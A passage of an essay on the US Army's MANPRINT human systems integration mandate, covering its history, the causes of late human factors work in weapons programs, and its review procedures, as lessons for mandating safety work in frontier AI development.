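# Lessons from mandated human systems integration for building safety into AI development

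## Background on human factors, defence procurement and frontier AI

Human systems integration (HSI) is the part of engineering management that deals with the people in a technical system: how many it needs, what skills and training they need, whether they can work the controls, and what might injure them. The US armed forces have required it in weapons programs, under several names, since the 1980s. The best-documented version is MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration), which the US Army started in the mid-1980s after its own studies found that new weapons were reaching units without enough maintainers, training or simulators.

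MANPRINT was a mandate, a rule that requires a program to include a discipline's work whether or not the program's engineers would have asked for it. A mandate can take the form of a regulation, statute, contract or licence. The Army has been trying to make one work for about forty years, with mixed results. Governments, customers and developers are now deciding how far to mandate safety work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

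### Human factors engineering

Human factors engineering means designing equipment, software and procedures to fit what people can perceive, decide and do. The usual example is the B-17 bomber of the Second World War. After landing, its pilots sometimes retracted the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis compared the B-17 with the C-47 transport, whose pilots did not make this mistake. The two controls were easy to mix up on the B-17, but on the C-47 they sat well apart and worked in different ways. Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tired wheel to the landing-gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever so pilots could tell them apart by touch. According to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022), the confusion almost disappeared, and the shaped controls became standard worldwide after the war.

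Chapanis changed the lever instead of trying to change the pilot, and other researchers soon applied the same reasoning to the rest of the cockpit. For the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), US Air Force staff used recorded interviews and written reports to gather 270 accounts of mistakes pilots had made in reading their instruments. They put "pilot-error" in quotation marks in the title and said they aimed to find better ways of designing instruments.

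The B-17 is an easy case, though, because a knob is cheap to change on an aircraft already in service. Much of HSI concerns features that are expensive to change by then, such as the number of crew seats or the space a mechanic has to reach the engine.

### HSI and its domains

Human factors engineering is only one branch, or "domain", of HSI. *Human Systems Integration*, a reference article for systems engineers by Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, warns against confusing the two. The other domains are easiest to understand from what happens when a program neglects them. *The Army Can Better Integrate Manpower, Personnel, and Training* (1985), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes several cases.

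Manpower is the number of people a system needs. The Army underestimated how many maintainers the Black Hawk helicopter would need, and had to start new recruiting efforts once the aircraft was in service. Personnel concerns the aptitudes and skills those people must have. Nobody analysed what skills the launcher crews of the Multiple Launch Rocket System needed, so the Army could not tell what would happen if it assigned less skilled soldiers. Training turns the available people into competent operators and maintainers. The Army fielded the M-1 tank before it had developed the maintenance courses.

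System safety deals with accidents, whether they begin with a human error or a failed part. Health hazards are conditions in ordinary use that can cause harm, such as noise, fumes and vibration. Survivability covers a crew's chances of avoiding or withstanding an attack.

These domains involve trade-offs. Cutting a crew from four to three saves manpower but may require better-qualified soldiers or longer training. The "integration" in human systems integration means managing these trade-offs. In the scheme that Schwartz and colleagues describe, one person on the engineering team is responsible for this and need not be an expert in any single domain.

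The services list the domains differently, largely because each list follows the organisation's existing offices. The Army began with six, which Rozmeki and Hinton (1986) set out in *System MANPRINT Management Plan*, a guide for program staff. Soldier survivability became the seventh when the U.S. Army (1994) reissued its MANPRINT regulation that October, as Zigler records in a review of that domain's first twenty years. All the lists below include manpower, personnel, training and human factors engineering, so the table shows only where they differ.

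| List | Safety and health | Survivability | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, 1986 | System safety; health hazards | None | None |
| US Army, from October 1994 | System safety; health hazards | Soldier survivability | None |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2016 | System safety; health hazards | None | Social and organisational |
| US Defense Department, 2017 | One combined domain | Force protection and survivability | Habitability (living conditions such as berths and ventilation) |

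### From wartime laboratories to MANPRINT

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had a human factors group by the late 1930s, but the military became involved because of the Second World War. The National Research Council report *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) dates Britain's Applied Psychology Research Unit to 1944 and records that each US service set up at least one laboratory of its own immediately after the war. The Army's main laboratory opened at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in 1951.

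Procurement officials also began to require human factors analysis from companies bidding for development work, so the US military was asking for such work before MANPRINT. The work itself was already decades old by then. *An Annotated Bibliography of MANPRINT-Related Assessments and Evaluations* (Middlebrooks, 2010) lists 1,026 reports on MANPRINT subjects, the earliest from 1953. With MANPRINT, in the 1980s, the Army joined the domains in a single program and tied them to its decisions about buying equipment.

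Sources disagree about when that happened. The National Research Council gives 1984, while Schwartz and colleagues give 1986. They are most likely dating different events, since the name and the campaign date from 1984 and the written rules from 1986. Middlebrooks credits General Richard Thompson, who led the Army Materiel Command, with coining the term in 1984, and GAO's bibliography includes a briefing from that October titled "How We Will Launch MANPRINT". In September 1985, GAO reported that the Army was still developing the policy on who was responsible for what. Booher (1987), in *Human Performance in a Technical Society*, cites the regulation with the date July 1986, the same month as Rozmeki and Hinton's guide. A headquarters directorate followed in 1987.

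The Navy began using a method called HARDMAN ("hardware versus manpower") in 1977 to estimate the people a new system would need, and the Army applied it to five systems in fiscal year 1984. The Defense Department issued a policy on manpower, personnel, training and safety for all the services in 1988, and in 2003 it made HSI a distinct topic in its main acquisition instruction. Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted the approach in the early 1990s under the name human factors integration. The Army has since dropped the MANPRINT label, and by 2015 its regulation had "Human Systems Integration" in the title.

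### How the Pentagon bought a weapon in the 1980s

A mandate of this kind has to apply at some point in the buying process, which in the 1980s had four phases: concept exploration, demonstration and validation, full-scale development, and production and deployment. At milestone reviews between phases, officials formally decided whether a program could enter the next one. David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, introduced these reviews in a memo in May 1969. By the end of 1982 the Pentagon had held 319 reviews on about 160 programs, according to Information Spectrum Inc.'s *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Defense Systems Acquisition Review Council* (1983), a study for the Pentagon's acquisition college. That total included 222 milestone reviews and 97 program reviews held at other points.

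For the largest programs, the Defense Systems Acquisition Review Council advised the Secretary of Defense, who made the decisions. The Army had its own council of senior managers, which made recommendations to the Secretary of the Army, and some programs went before both councils. Council membership mattered for human factors. Packard's original council consisted of the officials for research and engineering, logistics, finance and systems analysis. The assistant secretary responsible for manpower attended only if the chairman judged the review relevant and sent an invitation. By 1985, the Deputy Chief of Staff for Personnel or a representative took part in the Army's council.

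The first decision, which the Pentagon called Milestone 0, was whether a military need justified a program. If it did, concept exploration began. *Part 34* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, dates from 1983 and still uses the old phase names, so its current text gives a fair idea of what contractors learn at each phase. At the start, the buyer tells them what mission it needs to carry out and its goals for cost, schedule and capability. The buyer must not specify a particular system, and should avoid imposing government standards where practicable. Companies are free to propose their own designs. Contracts in this phase are short and are meant to refine a concept and reduce its technical uncertainties. Because companies have this freedom, a human factors requirement such as a limit on crew size will shape the early concepts only if the buyer has made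 it part of the need or listed it as a constraint.

At Milestone I the Secretary chose which concepts to carry into demonstration and validation, where contractors tried out their ideas. Much of the system's eventual cost was already settled by that milestone. The contractors then received the operational test conditions, performance criteria, life-cycle cost factors and anything else the government would use to choose between them, and they responded with a priced proposal for the next phase. The scoring of competing proposals, called source selection, gives a company a commercial reason to care about a requirement if it is among the criteria.

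At Milestone II the Pentagon selected a system for full-scale development and signalled its intent to deploy it. The contractor engineered the complete system and then priced production, using the latest figures for quantity, schedule and logistics. At Milestone III the Secretary decided whether to produce and field the system. The Pentagon has since reorganised the phases and replaced the milestone numbers with letters. In the National Research Council's *Industrial Methods for the Effective Development and Testing of Defense Systems* (2012), for example, Milestone C leads to production.

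HSI work should run through all of this, though its emphasis changes. The National Research Council's 2007 committee put most of the study of users, their tasks and their surroundings at the start, but wanted some of it to continue throughout, because new technology changes how people work in ways that nobody fully foresees. Specialists also help to write requirements, compare possible designs and test them with users.

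### How a company develops a frontier model

AI companies follow a roughly similar sequence, although the stages overlap and developers often go back a step. During planning, executives and senior researchers decide how large a model to train, how much computing power to use, what data to collect and what the model should be good at. Next comes pre-training, in which the model learns over weeks or months to predict text, and often images and other material, from enormous data sets. Research and engineering leads choose the model's structure, decide what to filter out of the data, and judge when the run has gone well enough to stop.

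A pre-trained model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers, on ratings by people or by other models, and on tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. At this stage, the company decides which behaviour to reward and which requests the model should refuse.

Internal use often begins before the public knows the model exists. Staff use it for coding and experiments, and managers decide who may use it, which tools and systems it can reach, and how much it may do unsupervised. Before release, executives review test results and decide whether to offer the model, to whom and with what safeguards. They may sell access or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but they cannot take back published weights. During operation, the company watches for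 misuse and faults, updates the model and eventually retires it. Customers decide what to connect the model to.

The safety disciplines are the specialisms that find and reduce hazards during development. Hazard analysts work out how a system could cause harm. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers intend, and evaluators test it for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Security staff protect it against theft and tampering, and human factors specialists study how people use it, supervise it and come to trust it too much. Only human factors overlaps much with HSI, which is mostly about the people around a machine, whereas many AI hazards lie in the model itself. A comparison with MANPRINT therefore concerns how organisations adopt a discipline they did not ask for, and has little to do with the technical content of the two fields.

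The two sequences also differ in who decides whether a project moves to the next phase. A weapons contractor has a buyer who can refuse to pay for that phase. An AI company is generally the designer, owner and reviewer of its model, and most of its customers come after the model is finished. It has no equivalent of Milestone I unless the company or someone with authority over it creates one.

Even where milestones exist, a mandate can produce plans that differ in how much they can change a design. Under Rozmeki and Hinton's guide, Army staff were to start a MANPRINT plan for every new system. The plan was to concentrate on influencing the design if the system had not yet reached Milestone I, and otherwise on whether the Army could staff the system and train people for it. Both kinds of plan had the same title, covered the same six domains and met the requirement, but only a plan started before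 Milestone I had much chance of changing the design. This raises the question of what makes a required discipline affect the design as well as the paperwork.

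## Why human factors requirements arrive late

Since 1964, long before MANPRINT, Pentagon policy had required program offices to plan for logistic support, including maintenance staff, throughout a system's development. GAO's *Effectiveness of U.S. Forces Can Be Increased Through Improved Weapon System Design* (January 1981) found that offices rarely began the necessary analysis while the design could still change, so the analysis had little or no effect on it. Several groups tried to work out why in the early 1980s.

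### The reviews of 1980 to 1985

For its 1981 report, GAO chose equipment already in service with problems that affected the mission and looked preventable, then traced each problem back to the decision that caused it. The problems included a tank hatch too narrow for a soldier in winter clothing and a handheld missile that missed because it startled the person firing it. Every cause GAO identified seemed to involve too little thought, during design, about how the services would operate and maintain the equipment. Tracing problems back is a reasonable way to look for causes, but it cannot show how often early neglect leads to trouble, because GAO deliberately chose preventable failures and did not look for programs that had skipped the same work and turned out fine.

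In August 1980, Generals George Blanchard and Walter Kerwin wrote a discussion paper for the Army Chief of Staff, *Man/Machine Interface – A Growing Crisis*. By GAO's account, they found that nobody was in charge of fitting manpower, personnel and training into weapons programs. The Army did not identify its needs early, estimated them badly and did not turn them into design requirements for contractors, who had no incentive to do the work well. Many efforts to fix this were under way, but the generals thought them fragmented and "based on reactions rather than vision".

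GAO went back to the Army between May and October 1984, interviewing officials at nine organisations and reading recent studies. In about four years the Army had prepared or sponsored more than 50 studies of these problems and of methods for solving them, but most of the problems from 1980 remained. Two Army organisations had each begun a new improvement plan by reviewing the old studies, listing the problems in them and confirming that they still existed. Some of this repetition is circular, since an office that starts from the last study's list will tend to find the same problems, but the Army Materiel Command's task force did visit field sites to check.

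*Reverse Engineering* (Promisel, Hartel and colleagues, 1985) examined fewer systems in more detail. General Maxwell Thurman, then the Army's personnel chief, had asked the Army Research Institute to find out how particular weapons came to be as they were. The researchers studied four systems: the Black Hawk helicopter, the Multiple Launch Rocket System, the Stinger anti-aircraft missile and the equipment for diagnosing faults in the M1 tank. For each one, they compared the requirements documents with the test results, identified weaknesses in performance, and searched the program's history for decisions that had contributed to them.

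This study and GAO's 1985 audit are not independent, so where they agree about the Black Hawk, they are largely one piece of evidence. GAO took its examples from 1984 Army reports, and the audit's bibliography includes the institute's separate reports on all four systems.

### Six causes

The Army's Deputy Chief of Staff for Personnel had to assess a program's manpower planning and human factors analysis before each milestone review. The office gave this job to staff officers without telling them how to do it, so each officer chose what to examine. The officers did not automatically receive the Human Engineering Laboratory's reports, which were meant to identify problems serious enough to keep a system out of its next phase. The office had recently created a standard assessment format, but GAO found that staff had used it for only one of the five systems that went before the Army's council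 in fiscal year 1984. Three organisations were also writing separate Army-wide improvement plans.

Requirements about people were often missing or vague when they could still have shaped a concept. Promisel and colleagues found that the Army wanted Stinger to be portable by one person but never defined "portable". It also wanted the Black Hawk to suit mechanics with the same skills as those who maintained the older Huey helicopter. Nobody had specified those skills, so engineers could not design to the requirement and testers could not check it.

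Even a clear requirement might not reach the company building the system. According to Price, Sawyer and Kidd's *A Review of Major Issues Relating to Human-Machine Integration* (1983), developers saw human factors work as a costly imposition, so officials waived or delayed the requirement. Contractors then left the work out of their bids, and the omission showed in the finished system. The review drew on 72 government reports and journal articles that were not chosen at random, and the three worked for a company that did human factors research for the Army. However, GAO's *Guidelines for Assessing Whether Human Factors Were Considered* (1981) addressed the same gap, directing government auditors to find out whether a contractor was bound by any manpower, training or human factors constraints, and whether the services had supplied baseline data with the request for proposals.

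Contractors also had little to gain from doing the work unasked. A company that spent money on making an engine easier to reach would have to recover it in a higher bid. The way the Army scored tests weakened the incentive further. When calculating the Black Hawk's reliability, officials could leave out failures that soldiers had caused. In a 1979 field test the helicopter went 3.32 hours between failures on that basis, but only 2.32 hours with human errors included, according to Promisel and colleagues. A design that provoked mistakes would therefore look better than it was. (Both figures are below the required 4.0 hours, which is hard to square with the researchers' conclusion that the hardware met its specification if one ignores human-caused failures.)

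Poor estimating methods were another cause of delay. A weapon conceived in 1980 might reach its users in 1990, but in 1981 GAO found no commonly accepted method or source of data for forecasting the skills of military personnel five to ten years ahead. Most of the military's human factors standards covered physical matters such as body size and gave designers little help with skill levels, staff turnover or the number of people available. Analysts also needed failure rates and repair times from similar equipment, but the Pentagon's maintenance records did not contain them in a usable form.

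These weak estimates were a problem for program managers, whose superiors judged them on development cost, schedule and technical performance. Making a system easier to support would raise development costs by a known amount and save an unknown amount years later. The manager would have to defend the extra cost, while the savings would go to whoever ran the system.

Perrow's *Organizational Context of Human Factors* (1982), written for the Office of Naval Research, extended this argument to designers and senior management. Perrow wrote that operators live with a bad design, and when they complain, everyone else assumes they are making excuses. Navy officers in design and procurement typically moved on after two or three years, which could be before a system arrived. In one of his examples, the Navy put a high-pressure steam plant designed without human factors specialists on about 100 ships,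 and it had 37 serious boiler explosions in five years. Perrow admitted that most of his account of designers and managers was conjecture, and that he knew of no systematic evidence or even good case studies. But Price and colleagues reached a similar view from their documents. They found that taking shortcuts on human factors rarely affected anyone's career, and that waiving the requirements is logical if speed and low early spending come first.

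### Lock-in

Lateness matters more because of lock-in, where early decisions fix later costs or properties and become expensive to reverse. Suppose a mechanic has to remove two helicopter parts to reach a third, and moving the third would save $1 million in labour over the life of the fleet. The figures are invented, but the steps are typical.

| When the program makes the change | Work needed | Total cost |
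|---|---|---|
| Design exists only as drawings | Redraw, $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Three prototypes exist | Redraw, and rebuild each prototype at $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Production tooling exists | All of the above, plus new tooling at $400,000 | $500,000 |
| 200 helicopters are in service | All of the above, plus $5,000 per helicopter | $1.5 million |

The change is worth making at any of the first three points, but at the fourth it costs more than it saves, so a sensible manager leaves the part where it is and mechanics work around it for decades. When the savings are uncertain, the change becomes hard to justify earlier. If the manager can demonstrate only $300,000 of savings, the design is effectively fixed once the tooling exists.

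Perrow heard of a case at Boeing in which the design of a navigation radio for the 767 airliner was almost final, but its knobs were very hard to turn. The human factors specialist told the designers, who were unmoved. Tests then showed that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn the knobs, but the designers rejected that evidence too. They gave way only after the specialist measured the force needed to turn the knobs on three earlier Boeing aircraft and formally presented the comparison. By then Boeing had ordered the equipment, and staff informally estimated that the problem cost about half a million dollars.

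This argument is often reduced to percentages. In 1985 GAO wrote that decisions made before Milestone I determine about 70% of a system's life-cycle cost. It credited "many studies" without naming any, and printed a chart called "Schedule of Decisions Affecting Life Cycle Cost". A January 1981 GAO report had included a chart with the same title and cited its source, the proceedings of an October 1977 industry symposium on Navy acquisition. In 1985 GAO left out its 1981 warning that some acquisition experts considered the percentages in the earlier chart quite high and possibly misleading, because decisions after Milestone II also matter a great deal.

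GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003), a review of four Navy ship programs, gives the other percentage: roughly 85% of a ship's total ownership cost is "locked in" by the second milestone, although the Navy has spent less than 10% of it. GAO cites only "Navy analyses" for this figure. The 85% does not conflict with the 70%, because the second milestone comes one phase after Milestone I. But the 85% reflects decisions about schedule and the number of ships to build as well as design, and better human factors work would not change most of those decisions.

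By GAO's figures, operating and support make up about 65% of a ship's total ownership cost, and personnel account for about half of that. The crew therefore costs roughly a third of the total, about as much as buying the ship.

The percentages are best treated as rules of thumb. It is unclear what "determined" means, since a design may imply a certain cost and still be possible to change, as with the B-17's landing-gear lever. The direction of the effect is much safer to rely on. Despite the experts' doubts, GAO found near-universal agreement in 1981 that early decisions offer the best chance to make a system easier to support. The numbers should not be applied to AI models, where different things are expensive to reverse.

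### The Black Hawk, the M1 and the rocket launcher

The Black Hawk program had plenty of time, with 14 years between the first requirements document in 1965 and initial service in 1979. Even so, Promisel and colleagues found that the Army had at various times underestimated the number of posts it needed in one maintenance specialty by 21% to 600%. The flight simulator fell behind because its developers had not kept up with changes in the helicopter's design. GAO reported that the Army had one simulator when a third of the helicopters had been built.

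The Army had also never properly defined what the Black Hawk had to do at night or when flying very close to the ground. Testers measured its "low-level" speed at 300 feet, an unrealistically high altitude, and the Army ended up without adequate safety guidelines for either kind of flying. In 1984 the Army Safety Center attributed half of the Black Hawk's accidents so far to human error, and crew error during night flights was the largest single factor. This is consistent with neglected requirements contributing to accidents, but without accident rates for a comparable helicopter, nobody can say how many crashes better requirements would have prevented.

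The M1 tank program lacked funds, so it postponed its support package until full-scale development started in late 1976. As a result, it never worked out the diagnostic equipment, manuals and mechanics' skills together. The Army then adapted an existing test set instead of designing a new one. The adapted set was so unwieldy and hard to connect to the tank that mechanics were reluctant to use it.

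Evaluators had warned during the second round of testing that the skills and aptitudes planned for the tank's maintainers were inadequate. In March 1984, 59% of the tank's hull mechanics were in the lower aptitude categories, compared with 47% of soldiers across the Army. The maintenance courses were still being developed that year, and the Army planned to introduce them without formally evaluating whether they worked.

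The Multiple Launch Rocket System program was rushed, merging phases and skipping Milestone II. Nobody had analysed what skills the launcher crews needed. The crews scored above other new soldiers on the Army's aptitude test in 1981, 1982 and 1983, so the Army may have been assigning abler people to the launcher than the job required. The Army did not create a new specialty for the system's repairers until mid-1981. It decided in early 1983 to develop a training device for them, just as the launcher was entering service, and the device was due two years later.

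One correction to the rocket system shows how sensitive these estimates can be. After the launcher entered service, the Army added three people to each ammunition platoon. This increased manpower by 8.5% but made as many as 20% more resupply vehicles available.

Promisel and colleagues traced the problems in all four systems to inadequate analysis at the concept stage. This left gaps in the requirements, and because testers designed their tests around the requirements, the tests missed many of the human problems. Officials therefore had little evidence that those problems mattered and little reason to do the analysis properly next time. The researchers also pointed out that vague missions and incomplete system descriptions damage every part of a design, so some of what looks like neglect of human factors was poor planning in general.

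### Did the discipline have anything to offer early?

Most of these explanations blame the Army and its contractors, and many come from people who worked in human factors. Another possible explanation, less flattering to the field, is that engineers left human factors until late because it had little they could use earlier.

Human factors requirements arrive late partly because they are hard to work out early. At the concept stage, a program office needs to know how many mechanics an aircraft will require, and of what ability, while the aircraft exists only as sketches. The discipline had no agreed way to estimate this. The Army was trying out the Navy's HARDMAN method, but GAO noted that nobody could judge the results until much later, when the Army knew what the systems really needed. Early designs also changed so often that analysts found it hard to start, and there were too few trained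 analysts. The Navy was short of specialists too. When an admiral agreed to recommend that the designers of its next fleet consult a Navy human factors group, Perrow asked how many specialists the group could assign and was told eight.

But preventing many of the failures did not require a forecast. Without any advance in psychology, the Army could have kept the Black Hawk's simulator up to date with the helicopter, or written the M1's maintenance courses before mechanics needed them. Perrow made the same point about control panels, noting that it takes little effort to avoid putting different scales on two similar dials, or a safety device where hardly anyone can reach it.

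Boeing found early human factors work useful. A sizable team worked with the flight-deck designers from the start of the 757 and 767 programs. While testing screen colours on pilots, the team discovered that two parts of its own group had nearly ordered different colour systems. The people Perrow interviewed thought the team had influenced the designers considerably, and for the better. Early involvement did not catch every problem, since the same program produced the stiff radio knobs.

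Price and colleagues concluded that Air Force and Navy aircraft programs kept human factors and manpower problems within reasonable bounds, while the Navy's surface ships and many Army systems were full of them. The comparison is rough, but these programs could all draw on much the same research, so the state of the science cannot explain the whole difference. It may explain part of it, because the discipline knew cockpits best and lacked methods for estimating the crew a ship would need or the mechanics a tank would need.

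The less flattering explanation is therefore convincing for manpower and personnel, where the forecasts were poor, but much weaker for equipment design and training, where programs skipped work that people already knew how to do. Lateness also contributed to the poor forecasts, because forecasters needed data on how soldiers performed with earlier equipment, and the Army's tests did not systematically collect it. A mandate could make a program office ask for a manpower estimate before Milestone I, but to get a useful estimate, the Army would also have to pay for better data and methods years before any particular program needed them.

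## What MANPRINT required and who enforced it

MANPRINT gave the Deputy Chief of Staff for Personnel, the general who manages the Army's people, a formal say in how other officials designed and bought equipment. The general had a direct stake in those decisions because each extra mechanic a new weapon needed had to come from elsewhere in the Army. *Army MANPRINT*, a 2008 briefing by the program's director, Drillings, described the program as the general's "only influence" over the future Army's manpower needs and spending.

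Harold Booher, a senior civilian, was MANPRINT's first long-serving director, from 1986 to 1995. Booher wrote in *Fellow Profile*, a career summary for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, that he had trained as an electrical engineer and spent eight years in patent work before moving into human factors. From 1982 to 1986 he headed a branch of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants. He held the Army post for nine years, far longer than the typical Navy posting that Perrow described.

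Unlike Booher's old employer, which could refuse a licence, his new office had no authority to refuse anything itself. It could present a formal position to the officials at a milestone review. Much of the money also stayed outside the office. The U.S. Army's *Human Factors Engineering Program* (1991), a companion to the main MANPRINT regulation, required the Army Materiel Command to fund human factors assessments of its smaller systems through the program offices and their sponsors, so a program office might help pay for a report that criticised it.

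### A howitzer goes through the procedure

Rozmeki and Hinton's 1986 guide includes a sample plan for the Advanced Field Artillery System, a self-propelled howitzer that would replace the M109. The plan is only an illustration, and its "update" is dated 17 months after the guide came out, but the howitzer was a real project. The Armored Family of Vehicles Task Force's *Armored Family of Vehicles (AFV) Phase I Report* (1987) lists it among 32 vehicles that the Army hoped to develop together. The report also contains a real MANPRINT plan for the whole family, which is a useful comparison.

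The procedure started when the Army identified a need for new equipment. The school responsible for that type of weapon, in this case the Field Artillery School, led a MANPRINT Joint Working Group. Other participants in the sample included the schools for maintenance and signals, the Human Engineering Laboratory, the Safety Center, the Surgeon General's office and the personnel chief's staff. The group had to start a management plan for every system, but it could decide that a system affected soldiers too little to justify maintaining the plan. It then only had to write down its reason and could leave the remaining sections blank. Rozmeki and Hinton gave a new 9mm cartridge as an example of such a system.

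One of the group's first products was a target audience description, a profile of the soldiers who would operate and maintain the equipment. The group started from Army records on the relevant job specialties and recorded aptitude scores, education, physical capacity and colour vision. In the howitzer sample, this takes a week and uses two weeks of staff time. The description then fed into the document that set the weapon's requirements, giving engineers the skill profile that the Black Hawk's requirements had lacked.

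The range of people that designers had to accommodate differed between programmes. The howitzer's designers were to lay out the crew's workspace for men between the 5th and 95th percentiles in size. The plan for the armoured vehicle family required maintenance tasks that anyone from a 5th-percentile woman to a 95th-percentile man could do.

The group set out its goals, worries and planned studies in the System MANPRINT Management Plan. One goal was that at least 90% of the howitzer's target audience be able to perform every critical task with 95% reliability. The howitzer also had to fire more than four rounds in 15 seconds and operate for three to five days without resupply. The plan assumed that the howitzer would need no extra manpower, job specialties or training time. The first unknown it listed was whether a crew of three or four could sustain operations.

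To find out, the sample schedules nine studies requiring $630,000 and about five years of staff time, although for some studies the two figures may count the same work twice. The study of crew workload does not begin until the last months of 1989, three years after the date of the plan, and until then everyone else has to assume that the smaller crew will work.

At this stage objections carried little weight, because the school approved its own plan and sent copies to the personnel chief's office and two other organisations for "information and comments". If money for a study ran out, the group could postpone or drop the study as long as it recorded why in the plan's audit trail. A later reviewer could then see what the group had skipped, but the requirement to record it did not make anyone do the work.

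Constraints from senior leaders were much stronger than a working group's own goals. The justification the Pentagon approved for the armoured family ruled out any increase in manpower, and the task force's charter, signed by the Army's Vice Chief of Staff, called for smaller crews. Rozmeki and Hinton imagined a case in which the Army's leaders demand a one-person crew and agree to re-examine the program if that proves impossible. A limit like that could stop a program, but a working group's goals could do so only if someone wrote them into a contract or a milestone decision.

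After Milestone I, the program manager took over responsibility for the howitzer's MANPRINT work from the school. This was practical because the manager now controlled the contracts, but the manager had little to gain from spending more on the work.

The rules were meant to offset this by reaching the contractors directly. Under the 1991 regulation, the Army Materiel Command had to put human factors requirements in its requests for proposals, make human factors a scoring criterion and place specialists on the boards that scored the bids. Automation Research Systems' *MANPRINT in the Source Selection Process* (1987), a handbook for the personnel chief's office, had the MANPRINT evaluators report straight to the board's chairman so that the technical or cost panels could not bury their findings. But evaluators could apply only the criteria in the request for proposals, so companies could ignore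 any soldier-related requirement its drafters had left out. The competition for the T800 helicopter engine shows most clearly how much weight the scores carried.

### Objections at the milestone review

MANPRINT replaced the personnel chief's improvised assessments with a fixed procedure. *MANPRINT in Acquisition*, an Army handbook (Brandenburg, 2000), describes it as it stood at the end of the 1990s.

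Specialists first wrote separate domain assessments. The personnel command covered manpower, personnel and training together. The Safety Center assessed accident risks, an Army medical centre assessed health hazards, and two parts of the Army Research Laboratory assessed human factors and survivability. Each organization used test results, design information and program documents to produce a list of risks. According to the handbook's chapter *The MANPRINT Assessment*, the human factors specialists had to look for design flaws serious enough to justify keeping a system out of its next phase.

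The laboratory's human factors staff combined these reports into a draft and sent it to the domain specialists, the program manager and the users' representative. The manager could correct mistakes, fix a problem or argue that it did not matter. The personnel chief's office then wrote and signed the final version, which went to the members of the Army's review council or to whichever official would make the decision.

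The personnel chief had no veto, so a signed objection could delay or stop a program only if the deciding official agreed. Even so, a program manager had reason to settle problems quietly before the review, and much of the procedure's influence probably came from those negotiations. Their results are hard to trace because a flaw the manager agreed to fix may never appear as an objection in the final assessment.

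The Army's definitions also made it easy for programs to proceed despite serious problems. A "major issue", ranked just below a "critical" one, was likely to cause injuries to friendly troops, extensive damage to the system, a large loss of performance or a serious shortage of trained people. The Army wanted major issues resolved as soon as possible in the next phase, so a program could pass its review with several unresolved.

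Independence was another weak point. The laboratory staff who drafted the combined assessment also helped programs with their MANPRINT work, so they might be reviewing a design they had advised on. Their advisory work gave them a better knowledge of the system, and another office signed the final assessment. But they had some reason to be lenient with program managers whose cooperation they would soon need again. Staffing was also thin. The personnel command had the resources to assess only major systems, so the laboratory covered smaller ones when someone required it.

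The Army Research Laboratory catalogued 583 assessments and evaluations that its staff and others had carried out under the MANPRINT regulation. This count does not show how many designs changed.

### HARDMAN and comparison with older equipment

An objection at a review is more persuasive when a number supports it. The Army's main method for estimating manpower needs was HARDMAN, which came from the Navy. The Army Research Institute's *HARDMAN Comparability Analysis Methodology Guide* (1985) set out the Army version in five volumes.

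Analysts had no repair records for a howitzer that had not been built, so they looked for existing equipment that did similar jobs. If no single predecessor was close enough, they combined parts of several systems into a hypothetical one. The updated howitzer sample starts with the M109, but uses the Bradley fighting vehicle for the chassis and the Multiple Launch Rocket System for some of the newer technology. The analysts then adjusted the older equipment's maintenance data for differences in the new design and worked out how many people the new howitzer would need.

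Suppose, with invented figures, that a battalion has 24 howitzers, each needing 50 turret repairs a year, and that each repair takes two mechanics three hours. The battalion needs 24 × 50 × 2 × 3 = 7,200 hours of work a year. If each mechanic has 1,800 hours a year for repairs, four mechanics can do it. Now suppose an automatic loader adds 25 repairs per howitzer a year. The total rises to 10,800 hours and the battalion needs six mechanics, which breaks the rule against extra manpower. The program can make the loader more reliable, make it quicker to repair, or ask the Army's leaders for two more mechanics.

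HARDMAN worked best when the new system resembled an old one. Rozmeki and Hinton warned that without a predecessor, the group would have to put off its MANPRINT decisions until it had data, when those decisions would cost more and achieve less. The method was therefore weakest for radically new designs, where the Army most needed a forecast. Its early versions also estimated how many people a system needed, but not how well they would perform.

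### IMPRINT and crew workload

In the mid-1980s, the Army began work on a set of programs that made this link. By 1995 it had merged nine of them into a single tool, IMPRINT, which the military still uses.

In IMPRINT, an analyst divides a mission into tasks and connects them in the order soldiers perform them. Each task has a duration, a chance of failure and at least one soldier assigned to it. The analyst also scores each task from 0 to 7 on how heavily it loads the soldier's sight, hearing, thinking and physical control. If a soldier does two tasks at once, the basic method adds their scores. The program then simulates the mission many times with varying durations and failures, and reports how often the crew succeeds and when each soldier is busiest.

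Suppose, again with invented figures, that a howitzer crew has 15 seconds to take a fire order by radio and check the automatic loader's display. The order takes 9 seconds and scores 5 for thinking, while the check takes 5 seconds and scores 4. One check in ten reveals a fault that takes another 6 seconds to clear. In a crew of four, the section chief takes the order while another soldier checks the loader, but in a crew of three the chief has to do both.

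| Arrangement | Chief's peak score for thinking | Time without a fault | Time with a fault | Finished within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four soldiers, tasks shared | 5 | 9 seconds | 11 seconds | 100% |
| Three soldiers, chief does both at once | 9 | 9 seconds | 11 seconds | 100%, if the chief can cope |
| Three soldiers, chief does one after the other | 5 | 14 seconds | 20 seconds | 90% |

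If the chief does both tasks at once, the thinking score reaches 9, above the top of the scale for a single task. If the chief does them in turn, the crew misses the deadline whenever a fault appears, and its 90% success rate falls short of the 95% in the sample plan. The crew might still manage with three people if the loader could clear its own faults, but that is now a requirement for the loader's designers, which an analyst can identify without building anything.

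The scores are judgements, though, and adding them is crude. People don't abruptly stop coping at a total of 7, and pairs of tasks with the same total may interfere with each other to very different degrees. A program manager who wants the smaller crew can challenge the scores, the durations or the fault rate, but these are specific assumptions that both sides can test in a mock-up.

### Booher's ten principles

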